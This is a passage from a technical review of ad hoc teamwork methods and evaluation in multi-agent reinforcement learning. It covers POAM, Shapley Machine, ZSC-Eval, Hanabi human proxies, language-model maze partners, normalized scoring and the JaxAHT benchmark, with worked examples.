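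Wang and colleagues tested POAM in five tasks. In a predator-prey game, three predators chase a prey that tries to escape, and the team earns a point for every step in which at least two of them touch it. The other four tasks are battles in the computer game StarCraft II, with a maximum return of about 20: five marines against six, eight against nine, ten against eleven, and three "stalkers" against five "zealots". To create uncontrolled teammates, the researchers trained one team with each of five multi-agent algorithms, called IQL, VDN, QMIX, IPPO and MAPPO. They compared POAM with three baselines:

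- IPPO-NAHT trains in the same mixed teams but has no model of its teammates.
- POAM-AHT trains as the only controlled agent, and the designer then copies it as often as necessary. It is equivalent to LIAM.
- Ordinary teams train only with their own members. Only the best of the five algorithms counts in each task.

POAM achieved the highest final return in predator-prey, five marines against six, and the stalker battle. In the two largest battles, IPPO-NAHT reached about the same return as POAM by the end of training.

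A teammate model may have had less to contribute in those battles. With ten marines, teams that mixed members from two algorithms still earned returns between 16 and 19, almost as high as teams from a single algorithm. With five marines, mixing reduced the return from between 17 and 19 to between 9 and 12. Wang and colleagues also left out tasks in which separately trained teams worked well together. That is reasonable for testing teammate models, but the five tasks probably overstate how much such a model would help in a typical game.

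Their cross-play results also show where copying one agent works. The table gives average returns with teammates from other algorithms. The best ordinary team came from QMIX in every task:

| Task | Players | Best ordinary team | Copies of one agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predator-prey | 3 | 4.4 | 9.1 |
| Stalkers against zealots | 3 | 13.8 | 19.1 |
| Five marines against six | 5 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
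| Eight marines against nine | 8 | 16.8 | 14.3 |
| Ten marines against eleven | 10 | 18.3 | 15.9 |

The copies had practiced with teammates from all five algorithms, while the ordinary teams had practiced only with their own members. This seems to have helped in the three-player tasks, where there are at most two copies, but in the largest battles it did not make up for the copies' poor coordination with each other. Ten copies playing together scored 12.2, compared with 19 to 20 for ordinary teams of ten.

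### New seeds and new algorithms

The main results come from games with the same five teams that POAM had trained with. To test it with unfamiliar teammates, Wang and colleagues created new teams by running the five algorithms again with new random seeds. POAM and IPPO-NAHT both scored lower with the new teams than with the familiar ones. POAM was significantly ahead of IPPO-NAHT in the same three tasks as before, but its lead was smaller in the two largest battles.

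This is good evidence that POAM's teammate model helps with conventions it has not encountered, though the algorithms and the game were the same as in training. Wang and colleagues call the new teams "out-of-distribution". *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (McAlinden, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows a similar procedure but describes the training and test teammates as coming from the same distribution, which seems more accurate when only the seeds are new.

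An appendix to the 2024 paper reports a harder test, in which the training and test teams came from different algorithms. POAM and IPPO-NAHT trained with teams produced by MAPPO, QMIX and IQL, then played with teams produced by IPPO and VDN. POAM again generally did better than IPPO-NAHT in all five tasks.

However, both test algorithms are closely related to algorithms in the training set. IPPO and MAPPO are multi-agent versions of PPO, and QMIX is a more flexible successor to VDN. In predator-prey, these two pairs also worked best together, scoring 8.8 for IPPO with MAPPO and 8.7 for VDN with QMIX, while all other pairs scored between 0.3 and 4.4. The pattern was much weaker with five marines. Training with VDN, QMIX and IQL and testing with IPPO and MAPPO would have kept each related pair on the same side of the split and made the test teammates less familiar.

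### Dividing the credit: Shapley Machine

In POAM, all controlled agents learn from the same team reward, so an agent that did nothing in a successful battle receives as much credit as the one that won it. In 2025, Jianhong Wang and colleagues modified POAM to divide the credit. Their algorithm, Shapley Machine, builds on the Shapley value, a 1953 rule for sharing a team's earnings. Each player receives the amount it adds to those earnings, averaged over all the orders in which the players could join. Suppose robot A would earn 2 alone, robot B would earn 4, and together they would earn 10. Robot A adds 2 if it comes first and 6 if it joins B, so its share is 4 and robot B's is 6.

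Computing these contributions directly would require knowing what every possible subset of the team could earn. Shapley Machine instead trains the agents' value estimates to satisfy three axioms that together single out the Shapley value:

- Efficiency means that the shares add up to the team's total.
- Symmetry means that interchangeable players receive equal shares. POAM already does this, because its shared networks give the same estimate to identical agents with identical histories.
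- Linearity means that if a game is a weighted sum of other games, each player's share is the same weighted sum of its shares in those games.

For efficiency, agent i learns from an adjusted reward:

R_i = R − α Σ [V_j(s) − γ V_j(s′)]

where R is the team's reward, V_j is agent j's value estimate, s and s′ are the current and next states, and the sum runs over all other agents. The bracket is the part of the reward that agent j's estimates account for. If the team earns 10 and the other two agents account for 3 and 4, then agent i keeps 3 when α = 1. A further term in the training loss pushes the agents' values to add up to the team's return.

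The experiments used an α of only 0.01, or 0.002 in the battle of five marines against six, because a larger α could make learning unstable while early estimates were inaccurate. With α = 0.01, agent i in the example would learn from a reward of 9.93, almost the full team reward. The proof that the algorithm learns Shapley values assumes that the axioms hold, but with such a small α, the learned values can probably approximate Shapley values only loosely.

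Linearity determines the longest return the critic uses. An n-step return adds up the next n rewards and the estimated value of the state that follows. Longer returns depend less on that estimate, which may be wrong, but they vary more from game to game. POAM's critic averages returns of every length up to the end of the game. Shapley Machine limits the length to the number of non-empty subsets of the team, which is 7 for three players and 31 for five. This choice assumes that larger subsets correspond to longer returns, since both take more data to estimate. With eight players there are 255 subsets but only 120 steps in a game, so in the two largest battles the critic uses returns up to the end of the game.

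Shapley Machine outperformed POAM in predator-prey, the stalker battle and five marines against six. In the two largest battles it only matched POAM, and learning was unstable until the researchers limited how much the value estimates could change in one update. Stopping the returns earlier, without dividing credit, also beat POAM in the three smaller tasks, so some of the improvement comes from the shorter returns. The uncontrolled teammates came from the same five algorithms as in the POAM experiments, and Jianhong Wang and colleagues describe no separate test with new teams.

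### Later N-agent methods

*An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory by dividing a team's value into two parts. Internal cooperation is what the controlled agents contribute alone and with each other. External teamwork is everything that involves an uncontrolled agent. If a designer controls robot A but not robot B in the example above, internal cooperation is worth 2 and external teamwork is worth 8, which is the 4 that B earns alone plus the 4 that the robots earn only together. A large external part can therefore come from teammates who would do well without the ad hoc agent.

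The paper turns Shapley Machine into a template that designers can apply to other algorithms. A variant called Banzhaf Machine drops the efficiency axiom. Wang, Li and colleagues applied the templates to IPPO and POAM and reported faster learning and better results with unfamiliar types and conventions. In some cases, dropping an axiom improved performance.

McAlinden and colleagues also give the critic the histories of the uncontrolled teammates. Earlier N-agent critics, including those of POAM and Shapley Machine, receive only the histories of controlled agents. Suppose a team scores 15 points on average with a strong teammate and 5 with a weak one, and an action adds 1 point in either case. A critic without the teammate's history predicts 10 in both games, so the action appears to gain 6 points with the strong teammate and lose 4 with the weak one. A critic with that history predicts 15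 or 5, so the action appears to gain 1 point each time. The average gain is 1 with either critic, but the estimates vary much less when the critic receives the teammate's history.

McAlinden and colleagues prove that, with the same estimate of the action's return, the extra information reduces the variation if

ρ > σ_V / (2σ_Q)

where σ_V and σ_Q are the standard deviations, over the teammates' possible histories, of the situation's value and the action's value, and ρ is the correlation between the two. In the example, the two values rise and fall together by the same amount, so ρ is 1 and the right side is 0.5. In their experiments, critics with the extra information did as well as or better than those without it. The agents themselves never receive this information, so it can improve training but tells them nothing about a stranger during play.

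Their controlled agents also choose in sequence, and each sees the earlier choices. In the three-player game, the second controlled agent could choose the opposite of the first, and the team would win 2/3 of the time without fixed roles. POAM's agents don't communicate, so they have to learn their roles in training.

### Scores for each number of controlled agents

To score a mixed team, Wang, Durugkar and colleagues average over every possible number of controlled agents:

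score = [R(1) + R(2) + … + R(M − 1)] / (M − 1)

where R(N) is the average return with N controlled agents. In the battle with ten marines, only one of the nine terms is for a single controlled agent among strangers. In four of them, the controlled agents are in the majority, so they could raise the score considerably by working well with each other.

Suppose one algorithm earns 9 points with up to four controlled agents and 19 points with five or more, while another earns 14.6 points however many agents it controls. Both average 14.6 points, but a company that supplies only one robot should choose the second.

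The rules of the predator-prey game make the average even harder to interpret. Only two of the three predators are needed to score, so two controlled agents can catch the prey without the stranger. When only one agent is controlled, the other two predators come from the same team and can catch the prey without it. Even so, the third predator affects the score in practice, as QMIX teams scored 23.3 with their own members but only 2.7 to 8.7 when mixed with members trained by another algorithm. This could be because two predators seldom catch the prey without help, or because a stranger gets in their way.

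Wang, Durugkar and colleagues report separate returns for each number of controlled agents only when comparing POAM with POAM-AHT. The two performed similarly with one controlled agent, but POAM earned higher returns with more, and the POAM-AHT copies did worse as their number increased. POAM's advantage over LIAM in these tests therefore comes from games in which the designer controls at least two players.

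The POAM paper doesn't break down returns by the number of controlled agents for IPPO-NAHT or for the tests with new seeds, so the lower scores with unfamiliar teams could come mainly from games with one controlled agent, or from all games equally. The researchers could have published the separate returns without running extra games, because they had to test every number of controlled agents to calculate the average. For Shapley Machine, Jianhong Wang and colleagues drew the number of uncontrolled agents at random for each test game and reported the average return.

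## Choosing teammates for the test

A "new" teammate might be a familiar program with one setting changed, or a person who has never played the game. An agent can do well with the program and fail with the person, so readers can't interpret its score without knowing where the test teammates came from and how much they differ from the agent's library or training population.

### Levels of unfamiliarity

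| Test teammate | What success shows | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New individual of a known type | The agent tolerates small differences in skill or timing | Behaviors that no type describes |
| New seed of a known training algorithm | It doesn't depend on the conventions of particular training runs | Conventions that this algorithm rarely or never produces |
| New training algorithm | It doesn't depend on one algorithm's habits | Teammates that did not learn by maximizing reward in a simulator |
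| Independently written program | It can work with rules that other people chose | Programs by authors with different instructions or code |
| Policy derived from human games | It can work with habits that are common in the recordings | People who play differently, and how people react to this agent |
| People | It can work with these people on this task | Other groups of people and other tasks |

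The levels classify teammates by source, which only roughly predicts their behavior. A hand-written program may play almost exactly like a training teammate, while a teammate trained from a new seed may settle on a convention that no training teammate used. The labels can also overstate how different the teammates are. For example, the students' pursuit programs came from one instructor's workshops, and POAM's test with new algorithms used close relatives of the training algorithms.

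At any level, teammates may also differ in how well they adapt. In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) argue that an agent trained only with inflexible partners learns to follow whatever convention its partner starts with. Suppose a cook begins with a division of labor that earns 6 points but could switch to one that earns 10. An agent that always follows the cook earns 6, while one that proposes the better division can earn 10. If the cook knows only the first division, neither agent can earn more than 6, so a test with only inflexible cooks would not reveal the difference between the agents. Sriraman and colleagues therefore train their agent with some partners that can follow several conventions but not all of them, so it has to find out what each partner can do.

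### Errors that make an agent look general

The most common error is to take training and test teammates from the same generator. In the lever game, if self-play chooses equally among the nine full-value levers, training an agent with teammates from 20 seeds will cover about eight of those levers on average. A teammate from a new seed will be a new policy, but about 91% of the time its convention will be a lever the agent has already met.

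The choice of test teammates can change which method looks best. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, ranked five training methods in Overcooked with several kinds of test partners. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, COLE, which builds its own training population as it learns, came first with self-play agents but fourth with people. This may be because COLE's population resembles self-play agents. *JaxAHT* suggests the same explanation for its finding that COLE did best with self-play teammates.

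Tuning on the test teammates also inflates scores. Suppose a designer tries 20 settings, each with a true score of 0.60 measured with a standard error of 0.05. The best of the 20 will appear to score about 0.69 on average. Picking the saved copy of an agent that does best in the test has the same effect. JaxAHT avoids this by choosing settings with validation teammates that appear in neither training nor the test. Validation teammates should preferably come from a different source than the test teammates, because otherwise the designer may still pick settings that suit the shared source.

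Some teammates are too accommodating to require adaptation. The self-sufficient cooks in the benchmark by Jing and colleagues earned nearly as much with a random player as with a trained agent. Others are so weak that the best response is to do everything alone, which an agent can do without recognizing its teammate. Wang, Zhang and colleagues split their test partners by skill and found that agents came closer to the best response with the weaker half. A test with mostly weak partners would therefore have made these agents look better.

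The game itself can also be too easy to reveal differences between methods. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that the methods they compared earned similar scores in two of the usual Overcooked kitchens, Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, where even self-play agents did well with new partners. The methods differed more in kitchens where the cooks had to share more resources or prepare several recipes.

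### Counting conventions with cross-play

A test with many teammates may still contain few conventions. To check, the designer can train a best response to each teammate and pair every best response with every teammate. Here are the returns in an invented case:

| | Teammate A | Teammate B | Teammate C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best response to A | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| Best response to B | 9 | 10 | 2 |
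| Best response to C | 1 | 2 | 10 |

Every teammate earns 10 with its own best response, so dividing a return by 10 gives the best-response-normalized return. The policy in the first row has normalized returns of 1, 0.9 and 0.2. Their mean is 0.70, a respectable score for a policy that has learned to play with only one of the three teammates.

A and B respond similarly to every policy in the table, so they arguably follow one convention. The policy averages 0.95 with that convention and 0.2 with C's, so its mean over conventions is 0.575. The gap between this figure and the ordinary mean over teammates grows as the test includes more near copies of A and B. With eight teammates like A and B and one C, the ordinary mean would be 0.87, while the mean over conventions would still be 0.575.

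Sriraman and colleagues use this idea to balance training. They describe each policy by its returns with all the others, cluster policies with similar returns, and give each cluster equal weight. In the invented example, the columns for A and B differ by at most 1 point in any row, while C's column differs from each of them by at least 7.

The method needs the number of conventions in advance. In the example, assuming three conventions gives a score of 0.70 and assuming two gives 0.575, so the designer should settle the grouping before seeing the agent's scores. Both scores also weight the conventions equally, which is an assumption. If nine out of ten future teammates play like A or B, the policy's expected score is 0.875. Reporting a separate score for each convention lets readers apply their own weights.

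The table also shows how much an agent can gain by adapting in this test. An agent that recognized every teammate immediately would average 10 points, while the best of the three fixed policies averages 7. If the best fixed policy averaged 9.8, even a perfect score would be weak evidence that an agent adapts.

However, low returns between mismatched pairs don't prove that their conventions differ. A best response may fail with another teammate because a slight difference in timing leads it into positions it has never seen. JaxAHT therefore also compares recordings of how the matched pairs behave.

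### Failures caused by unfamiliar states

*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis et al., 2025) illustrates this with a guessing game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. Whichever button she presses, the number is odd for one animal and even for the other, so Bob can work out what she saw without any prior agreement. But a Bob trained by self-play fails with other Alices because he has learned only the bulbs that his own Alice lights. A Bob trained with an Alice who presses buttons at random guesses correctly with any Alice.

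To see how often this happens in the original Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents by ordinary self-play in each of five kitchens. They then trained ten more, periodically had these agents play one another, and stored every tenth state of those games. Each of these agents then continued to train with copies of itself, but started its games from the stored states. Different agents never trained together, so they could not practice a shared convention.

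In two kitchens, ordinary self-play agents already did about as well with one another as with their own copies. The average returns in the other three were:

| Kitchen | Ordinary training, own copy | Ordinary training, other agents | Stored states, own copy | Stored states, other agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
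| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that most failures came from unfamiliar states, and that the original Overcooked is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination. The evidence is strong for Forced Coordination, where the gap between agents' scores with copies of themselves and with other agents nearly disappeared. In Coordination Ring, the gap only fell from 118 to 71 points, so some agents may still have had incompatible conventions, such as walking in opposite directions.

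The stored states also came from games among the agents that later played the test. The experiment is therefore good evidence about why these agents failed, but it doesn't show that they would do well with partners outside this group.

OvercookedV2 adds kitchens where experience with more states is not enough for agents to coordinate. In some, only one cook can see the recipe and has to communicate it, for example by pressing a button that deducts points. In the simpler kitchen with such a button, ordinary self-play agents averaged 154 with their own copies and −55 with one another. Training from stored states raised these averages to 156 and −17. Agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play averaged 46 with one another, the best result there but still far below the self-play agents' average with their own copies.

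Designers can look for the same problem in other games. They can record states from games with a new teammate, then start games from those states with a familiar teammate. If the agent still fails, unfamiliar states are at least part of the problem.

### How ZSC-Eval selects test partners

ZSC-Eval generates many candidate partners and picks a small set that requires different responses. It does this in six steps:

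1. The designer lists events that can happen in the game, such as picking up an onion or delivering a dish.
2. For each candidate, the program draws random bonuses and penalties for a few of these events and adds them to the game's reward. The original reward remains, so that the candidate still has a reason to finish the task.
3. The candidate learns from this modified reward while its partner learns from the original one. The partner becomes an approximate best response.
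4. The program counts how often each event occurs in the best response's play. These counts form a vector θ.
5. It samples many sets of candidates and keeps the one whose best responses differ most.
6. It adds earlier saved versions of the chosen candidates, which earn about half as much with the same best responses. This varies the partners' skill.

To measure how much the best responses in a set differ, the fifth step uses the determinant of a matrix K with entries

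K_ij = θ_i · θ_j

For two vectors of length 1 with dot product s, the determinant is 1 − s². It is 1 if the best responses have no events in common and about 0.02 if s is 0.99, so a near duplicate adds almost nothing. With this definition, the determinant is zero for any set with more partners than event types, so a short list of events limits the size of the test set.

This measure compares the responses that partners require, not the partners' own behavior. BRDiv, the algorithm for generating training teammates, does the same, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues gave the measure a confusingly similar name, BR-Div.

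They also tested five training methods with people and compared the resulting ranking with those from three kinds of artificial partners. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order as with people:

| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ZSC-Eval's selection | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Policies that imitate people | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

This is encouraging for ZSC-Eval, but it covers only two kitchens. With five methods, a single swap of neighboring ranks also lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9. The partners depend on the designer's list of events. If nobody lists waiting at a doorway as an event, no bonus or penalty will produce a cook that persistently waits there. Because every candidate keeps the game's reward, the test leaves out teammates with entirely different goals.

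### Human proxies

Testing with people is expensive and hard to repeat, so researchers often use policies that imitate them, called human proxies. For the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built four proxies that play Hanabi, two for two-player games and two for three-player games. They first trained networks to predict people's moves, using 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live.

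These imitators broke down in positions that the recordings seldom covered. In the challenge, a team that makes three mistakes scores zero, and the three-player imitators did so in about 71% of games with their own copies. The researchers therefore trained them further by self-play, minimizing

(1 − λ) × reinforcement-learning loss + λ × KL(imitator ‖ proxy)

where λ controls how strongly training keeps the proxy close to the imitator. This reduced the share of zero-score games to 0.27%.

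To check that the proxies still played like people, Dizdarević and colleagues tested them on human games they had not trained on. The proxies' most probable move matched the person's 63% of the time in two-player games and about 44% in three-player games, both somewhat below the imitators' rates. The proxies gave hints about as often as people did and had about as much information about the cards they played. These averages can match even if a proxy gives hints in the wrong situations. Dizdarević and colleagues call games between people and proxies the ultimate validation, but leave them to future work.

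All the recorded games follow the H-group conventions, a collection of strategies that players on hanab.live learn and combine. The two proxies for each game size also score about as well with each other as with copies of themselves, so a designer who uses cross-play scores to count distinct conventions should probably count the pair as one. An agent that does well with these proxies may still fail with people who never learned the H-group conventions.

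The challenge makes it hard to tune agents to the test partners. Its organizers keep the proxies on a server and have released only 3,079 of the games. Participants register in advance and get a single run of 1,000 games. One reference result suggests why these limits matter. An agent trained with an imitator of the released two-player games scored 19.41 with the proxies. When the imitator had learned from the full dataset, the score rose to 22.59, almost as high as the 22.76 that the proxies score with copies of themselves. The extra data may have made the imitator better, but it also made it closely resemble the test partners.

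Off-belief learning, which discourages arbitrary conventions and uses no human games, was the best entry in the first results for the two-player game, scoring 21.04. An agent that Dizdarević and colleagues trained with Fictitious Co-Play scored 14.01, although its training population held 144 saved policies from 36 seeds. They trained only one such agent, so this is weak evidence about the method in general, but it shows that a large population from one generator can lack the conventions people use.

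### Language-model teammates

Language models can talk to strangers without an agreed protocol, which makes them natural candidates for a test set. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested 32 of them on 6 × 6 mazes. Each of two models receives a text map with about half the cells hidden, and together the maps show the whole maze. The models have up to 50 turns to find a route and must agree on every move, but they can choose how to describe it. Another model then extracts the agreed route from the conversation so that a program can check it against the maze. The score is

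(a − b) / a

where a is the length of the shortest route and b is the distance still to go from the last valid position. If the shortest route has eight steps and the pair stops two steps short, it scores 0.75.

Davidson and colleagues first tested each model alone, once with the complete map and once with both partial maps. They then paired each model with a copy of itself, and some models with different models. Working alone, about half the models solved nearly every maze with the complete map. Around a third did significantly worse when they had to combine the two partial maps. Nearly all scored lower when paired with a copy of themselves than they did alone.

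In one failed conversation, a model gave coordinates as row and column, while its copy read them as column and row. Agents trained together by self-play would have settled on an order during training, but two copies of a language model may still have to agree on one in conversation.

Among the mixed pairs, OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when it spoke second. When o3 spoke first, it defined a coordinate system and asked for the information it was missing. When it spoke second, it partly copied its partner's vaguer style. A single opening message from o3 also helped considerably when a weaker model then took over. Some pairs, such as GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, did worse than either model did with a copy of itself.

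These scores are for particular models from 2025 and may not hold for newer ones. The solo baseline is still useful because it distinguishes poor teamwork from poor maze-solving. A test should also include both speaking orders, since o3's score differed between them.

It is harder to judge how unfamiliar a language model is as a teammate, because two companies' models may have learned from much of the same text, and outsiders usually cannot check. The prompt can also change the teammate's conventions. In the two-player Hanabi challenge, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 5.43 points with a basic prompt and 9.91 when the prompt also described the H-group conventions. A designer therefore has to record the prompt as well as the model version.

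### Building and documenting a test set

A designer can combine these precautions in the following procedure:

1. Describe the teammates the agent is likely to meet, including their skill, their goals and whether they adapt.
2. Assign whole sources to training, validation or the test. Closely related algorithms, students from one course and models from one family should stay together.
3. Collect candidates from several levels of unfamiliarity, and train an approximate best response to each. Report candidates separately if a random player does almost as well with them as the best response does.
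4. Run cross-play, group the candidates into conventions, and fix the groups and their weights.
5. Measure how far each candidate lies from the library.
6. Choose all settings with the validation teammates, then run the test once, with the agent in every position or speaking order.

The rest of the setup should stay the same across levels. *PACT* (2025), which studies teams with several controlled agents, builds its teams the same way for both tests and changes only the source of the uncontrolled teammates. If the team size or the kitchen also changed, a lower score could have several causes.

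For the fifth step, the designer needs two distances. One compares actions. Jing and colleagues used the Hamming distance, which is the share of situations in which two policies choose different actions, to confirm that their hand-written cooks differed from the training teammates. If a teammate acts partly at random, the designer can compare action probabilities instead. The other distance is the share of the return that the agent would lose by treating teammate t as the most suitable type in its library:

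loss(t) = 1 − max over k of J(BR(k), t) / J(BR(t), t)

where k runs over the types, BR(k) is the best response to type k, and J is the return. For an agent without named types, k runs over the training population.

Suppose the library holds only teammate A from the cross-play example. The record might then look like this, with invented action distances and an additional teammate D:

| Test teammate | Source | Actions that differ from A's | Loss |
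| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B | New seed | 5% | 0.1 |
| C | Independently written program | 45% | 0.8 |
| D | Independently written program | 40% | 0 |

C and D come from the same kind of source and differ from A in a similar share of their actions, but only C requires a new response. An agent that always plays the best response to A would earn normalized returns of 0.9, 0.2 and 1, again averaging 0.70, and nearly all of the shortfall would occur with C.

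When the teammates are people, the designer cannot calculate the loss exactly because nobody can train a best response to a person over millions of games. The designer can still record how well the closest type predicts each person's moves, how experienced the person is, and which conventions they have learned.

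## Scoring the agent and finding out what earned the score

After the test games, the designer has an average return for each teammate and usually wants to summarize these returns in one number. Their mean can mislead because some teammates allow much higher returns than others. A return of 3 is poor if the best response to that teammate earns 10, and perfect if it earns 3.

### Best-response-normalized return

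In *ZSC-Eval*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues correct for this by dividing the agent's return with each teammate by what the best response earns with the same teammate:

normalized return = J(π, t) / J(BR(t), t)

Here π is the agent's policy, t is the teammate, and J is the expected return. A score of 1 means the agent did as well as the best response. *JaxAHT* uses the same measure.

Suppose the best responses to teammates A and B earn 10 and 3. Three invented agents then compare as follows:

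| Agent | Return with A | Return with B | Mean return | Normalized, A | Normalized, B | Normalized mean | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 8 | 3 | 5.5 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Y | 10 | 1 | 5.5 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Z | 5 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

Agents X and Y have the same mean return, because Y earns 2 points more than X with partner A and 2 points fewer with partner B. But 2 points is a fifth of the maximum return with A and two thirds of the maximum with B, so X scores clearly higher after normalization.

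Whether to give every teammate equal weight in this way depends on what the score is meant to measure. If each point is a meal sold, and teammates A and B turn up equally often, then agents X and Y are equally useful to the restaurant, and the mean return reflects this better. The normalized mean is better for measuring how well an agent adapts to different teammates.

The ratio becomes unstable when the best response earns very little. In a kitchen that deducts points for wrong dishes, an agent might earn −18 with a cook whose best partner earns 2. Its normalized return would be −9, enough to cancel out perfect scores with nine other teammates.

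A high ratio can also include points that the teammate would have earned anyway. Suppose a self-sufficient cook earns 50 with its best response, 40 with the agent and 35 with a random player. The agent's normalized return is 0.80, but the random player's is 0.70. Subtracting the random player's return from the numerator and denominator gives (40 − 35) / (50 − 35) = 0.33, which better reflects what the agent contributed.

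### Means, worst cases and confidence intervals

In the table, Y does better than Z on the normalized mean but worse in the worst case. The designer of a rescue robot may prefer Z, because the robot cannot choose its teammates and a failed rescue is much worse than a slow one.

The worst-case score is more sensitive to chance, and it tends to fall as the test set grows. If an agent's true score is 0.80 with each of 12 teammates, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.05, the lowest measured score will be about 0.72 on average. The designer can avoid this bias by finding the worst teammate in one set of games and scoring the agent with that teammate in new ones.

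Wang, Zhang and colleagues instead use the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores to make the result statistically more reliable. In ad hoc teamwork, this can hide the most important failures. An agent that scores 0.95 with ten teammates and 0.10 with two has a mean of 0.81 but an interquartile mean of 0.95. The researchers also recommend reporting the range of the middle half of the scores, but here that range would leave out both failures, which are visible only in the separate results for each teammate.

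Small differences between agents' scores may also be due to chance. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested seven training methods in a soccer simulation, the top five had normalized scores between 0.75 and 0.81. The 95% confidence interval was 0.69 to 0.84 for the lowest of the five and 0.75 to 0.89 for the highest. Self-play scored 0.20, with an interval of 0.14 to 0.24. These results show that self-play was much worse, but they don't establish an order among the top five.

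A confidence interval accounts for only some sources of random variation. *JaxAHT* calculates its intervals by repeatedly resampling the results for each teammate separately, so the set of teammates stays the same. The intervals show how much the score might change if the researchers repeated the experiment with these teammates. They can be narrow even if the agent would fail with a teammate outside that set.

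### Inference loss and library loss

An agent may score poorly because its library lacks the teammate's type, because it fails to recognize a type that is there, or because it plans badly even when it knows the type. The designer can separate these causes by testing the same agent under three conditions. Here are invented normalized scores with three teammates:

| Condition | Teammate C | Teammate D | Teammate E | Mean |
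| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent knows the true type | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| The true type is in the library, but the agent has to infer it | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| The designer has removed the true type | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

On average, the agent loses 0.05 from having to infer the type and 0.30 from the missing type. It also loses 0.05 when it knows the type. This loss must come from its planning or from an error in the estimated best response.

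Nearly all of the loss from missing types occurs with E. To find out why, the designer can tell the agent which of the remaining types works best with E. If the agent's score then rises from about 0.05 to 0.65, the smaller library was good enough for the higher score, and the agent had lost about 0.60 by trusting the wrong type. A cautious fallback or a better update rule might recover much of that loss without any new types. If the score stays at about 0.05, the agent needs a new type or a way to learn one.

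A fourth test should use the same agent without any teammate model. If this agent averages 0.65, reasoning about types raises the score when the true type is in the library (0.90) and lowers it slightly when the true type is missing (0.60).

The comparison works only if the planner, the starting positions and the number of games stay the same. The designer also has to remove any types that closely resemble the missing one. Otherwise the agent may switch to one of them, and the drop in score will look small. In robot soccer, Barrett and Stone tested only the first two conditions.

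Agents with learned embeddings have no entry to delete, so the designer must retrain them without the teammate in question and related teammates. Retraining takes a lot of compute, but removing one group of teammates at a time keeps the number of training runs manageable.

Measuring recognition directly also helps. Ribeiro and colleagues test separately whether RecBayes helps teams finish their tasks quickly and whether it can identify the team and task from its observations. An agent can confuse two teams without playing worse if both need the same response, and it can identify every team correctly but still play badly with them. When a teammate is outside the library, no label is correct, so the designer can only measure the return.

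### The JaxAHT benchmark

JaxAHT's researchers compared methods in five tasks: level-based foraging on 7 × 7 and 12 × 12 grids, the Overcooked kitchens Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, and Mini Hanabi, which has three colors and three ranks. The library's test teammates come from three kinds of sources:

- Hand-written programs. The foraging programs include one that waits until its partner is standing next to the food. The Overcooked cooks either handle only onions, handle only plates and deliveries, or do everything. Hanabi has eight rule-based players.
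- Policies trained with BRDiv, L-BRDiv, CoMeDi and IPPO.
- Policies based on human games, for Overcooked and foraging only. For foraging, the researchers recorded 180 people playing eight games each with a bot.

The researchers kept 1,299 of the 1,440 recorded foraging games after excluding players who seemed not to be trying. One criterion was standing idle for more than 15% of moves. This may have removed people who were deliberately waiting for their partner, as one of the hand-written programs does.

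To check that the test teammates differed, the researchers paired every teammate with each teammate's best response. Matched pairs usually earned more, but some best responses also worked well with other teammates, especially teammates from the same source. The test therefore contains fewer distinct conventions than teammates, but the score still weights teammates equally.

They also trained a neural network to identify which teammate and best response were playing in a recorded game. In Coordination Ring, the network's internal representations of different pairs hardly overlapped. This shows that the pairs were distinguishable, but not that an agent has to treat them differently, since the network had learned to pick up any difference between them.

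### Tuning and training budgets

The researchers tried 140 combinations of settings for each method and task, except for Fictitious Co-Play, where they tried all 90 available combinations. They chose the combination that scored highest with a separate set of validation teammates. The settings made a large difference to the scores, so comparing a carefully tuned method with a poorly tuned one could easily reverse their ranking.

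IPPO, BRDiv, L-BRDiv and CoMeDi produced both the validation teammates and the trained test teammates, so the chosen settings may still suit these four algorithms. The benchmark also compares BRDiv, L-BRDiv and CoMeDi as ways to generate training teammates, and Fictitious Co-Play builds its population with IPPO. An agent trained with a CoMeDi population, for instance, meets new CoMeDi teammates in the test. Scores with only the hand-written and human-derived teammates would therefore better measure how the agents handle unfamiliar kinds of teammates.

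The training budgets, in millions of game steps, were as follows. Coordination Ring had larger budgets because methods learn more slowly there:

| Method | Search, most tasks | Search, Coordination Ring | Benchmark, most tasks | Benchmark, Coordination Ring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training an agent with a given population | 7 | 15 | 30 | 60 |
| Generating teammates, then training an agent | 130 | 260 | 195 | 390 |
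| Training teammates and agent together | 130 | 260 | 195 | 390 |

These limits make the comparison fairer than letting each method's inventors choose how long to train it. But the search may favor settings that lead to fast learning over ones that would do better in the longer benchmark runs. The final comparison used five random seeds per method, which is few for detecting small differences.

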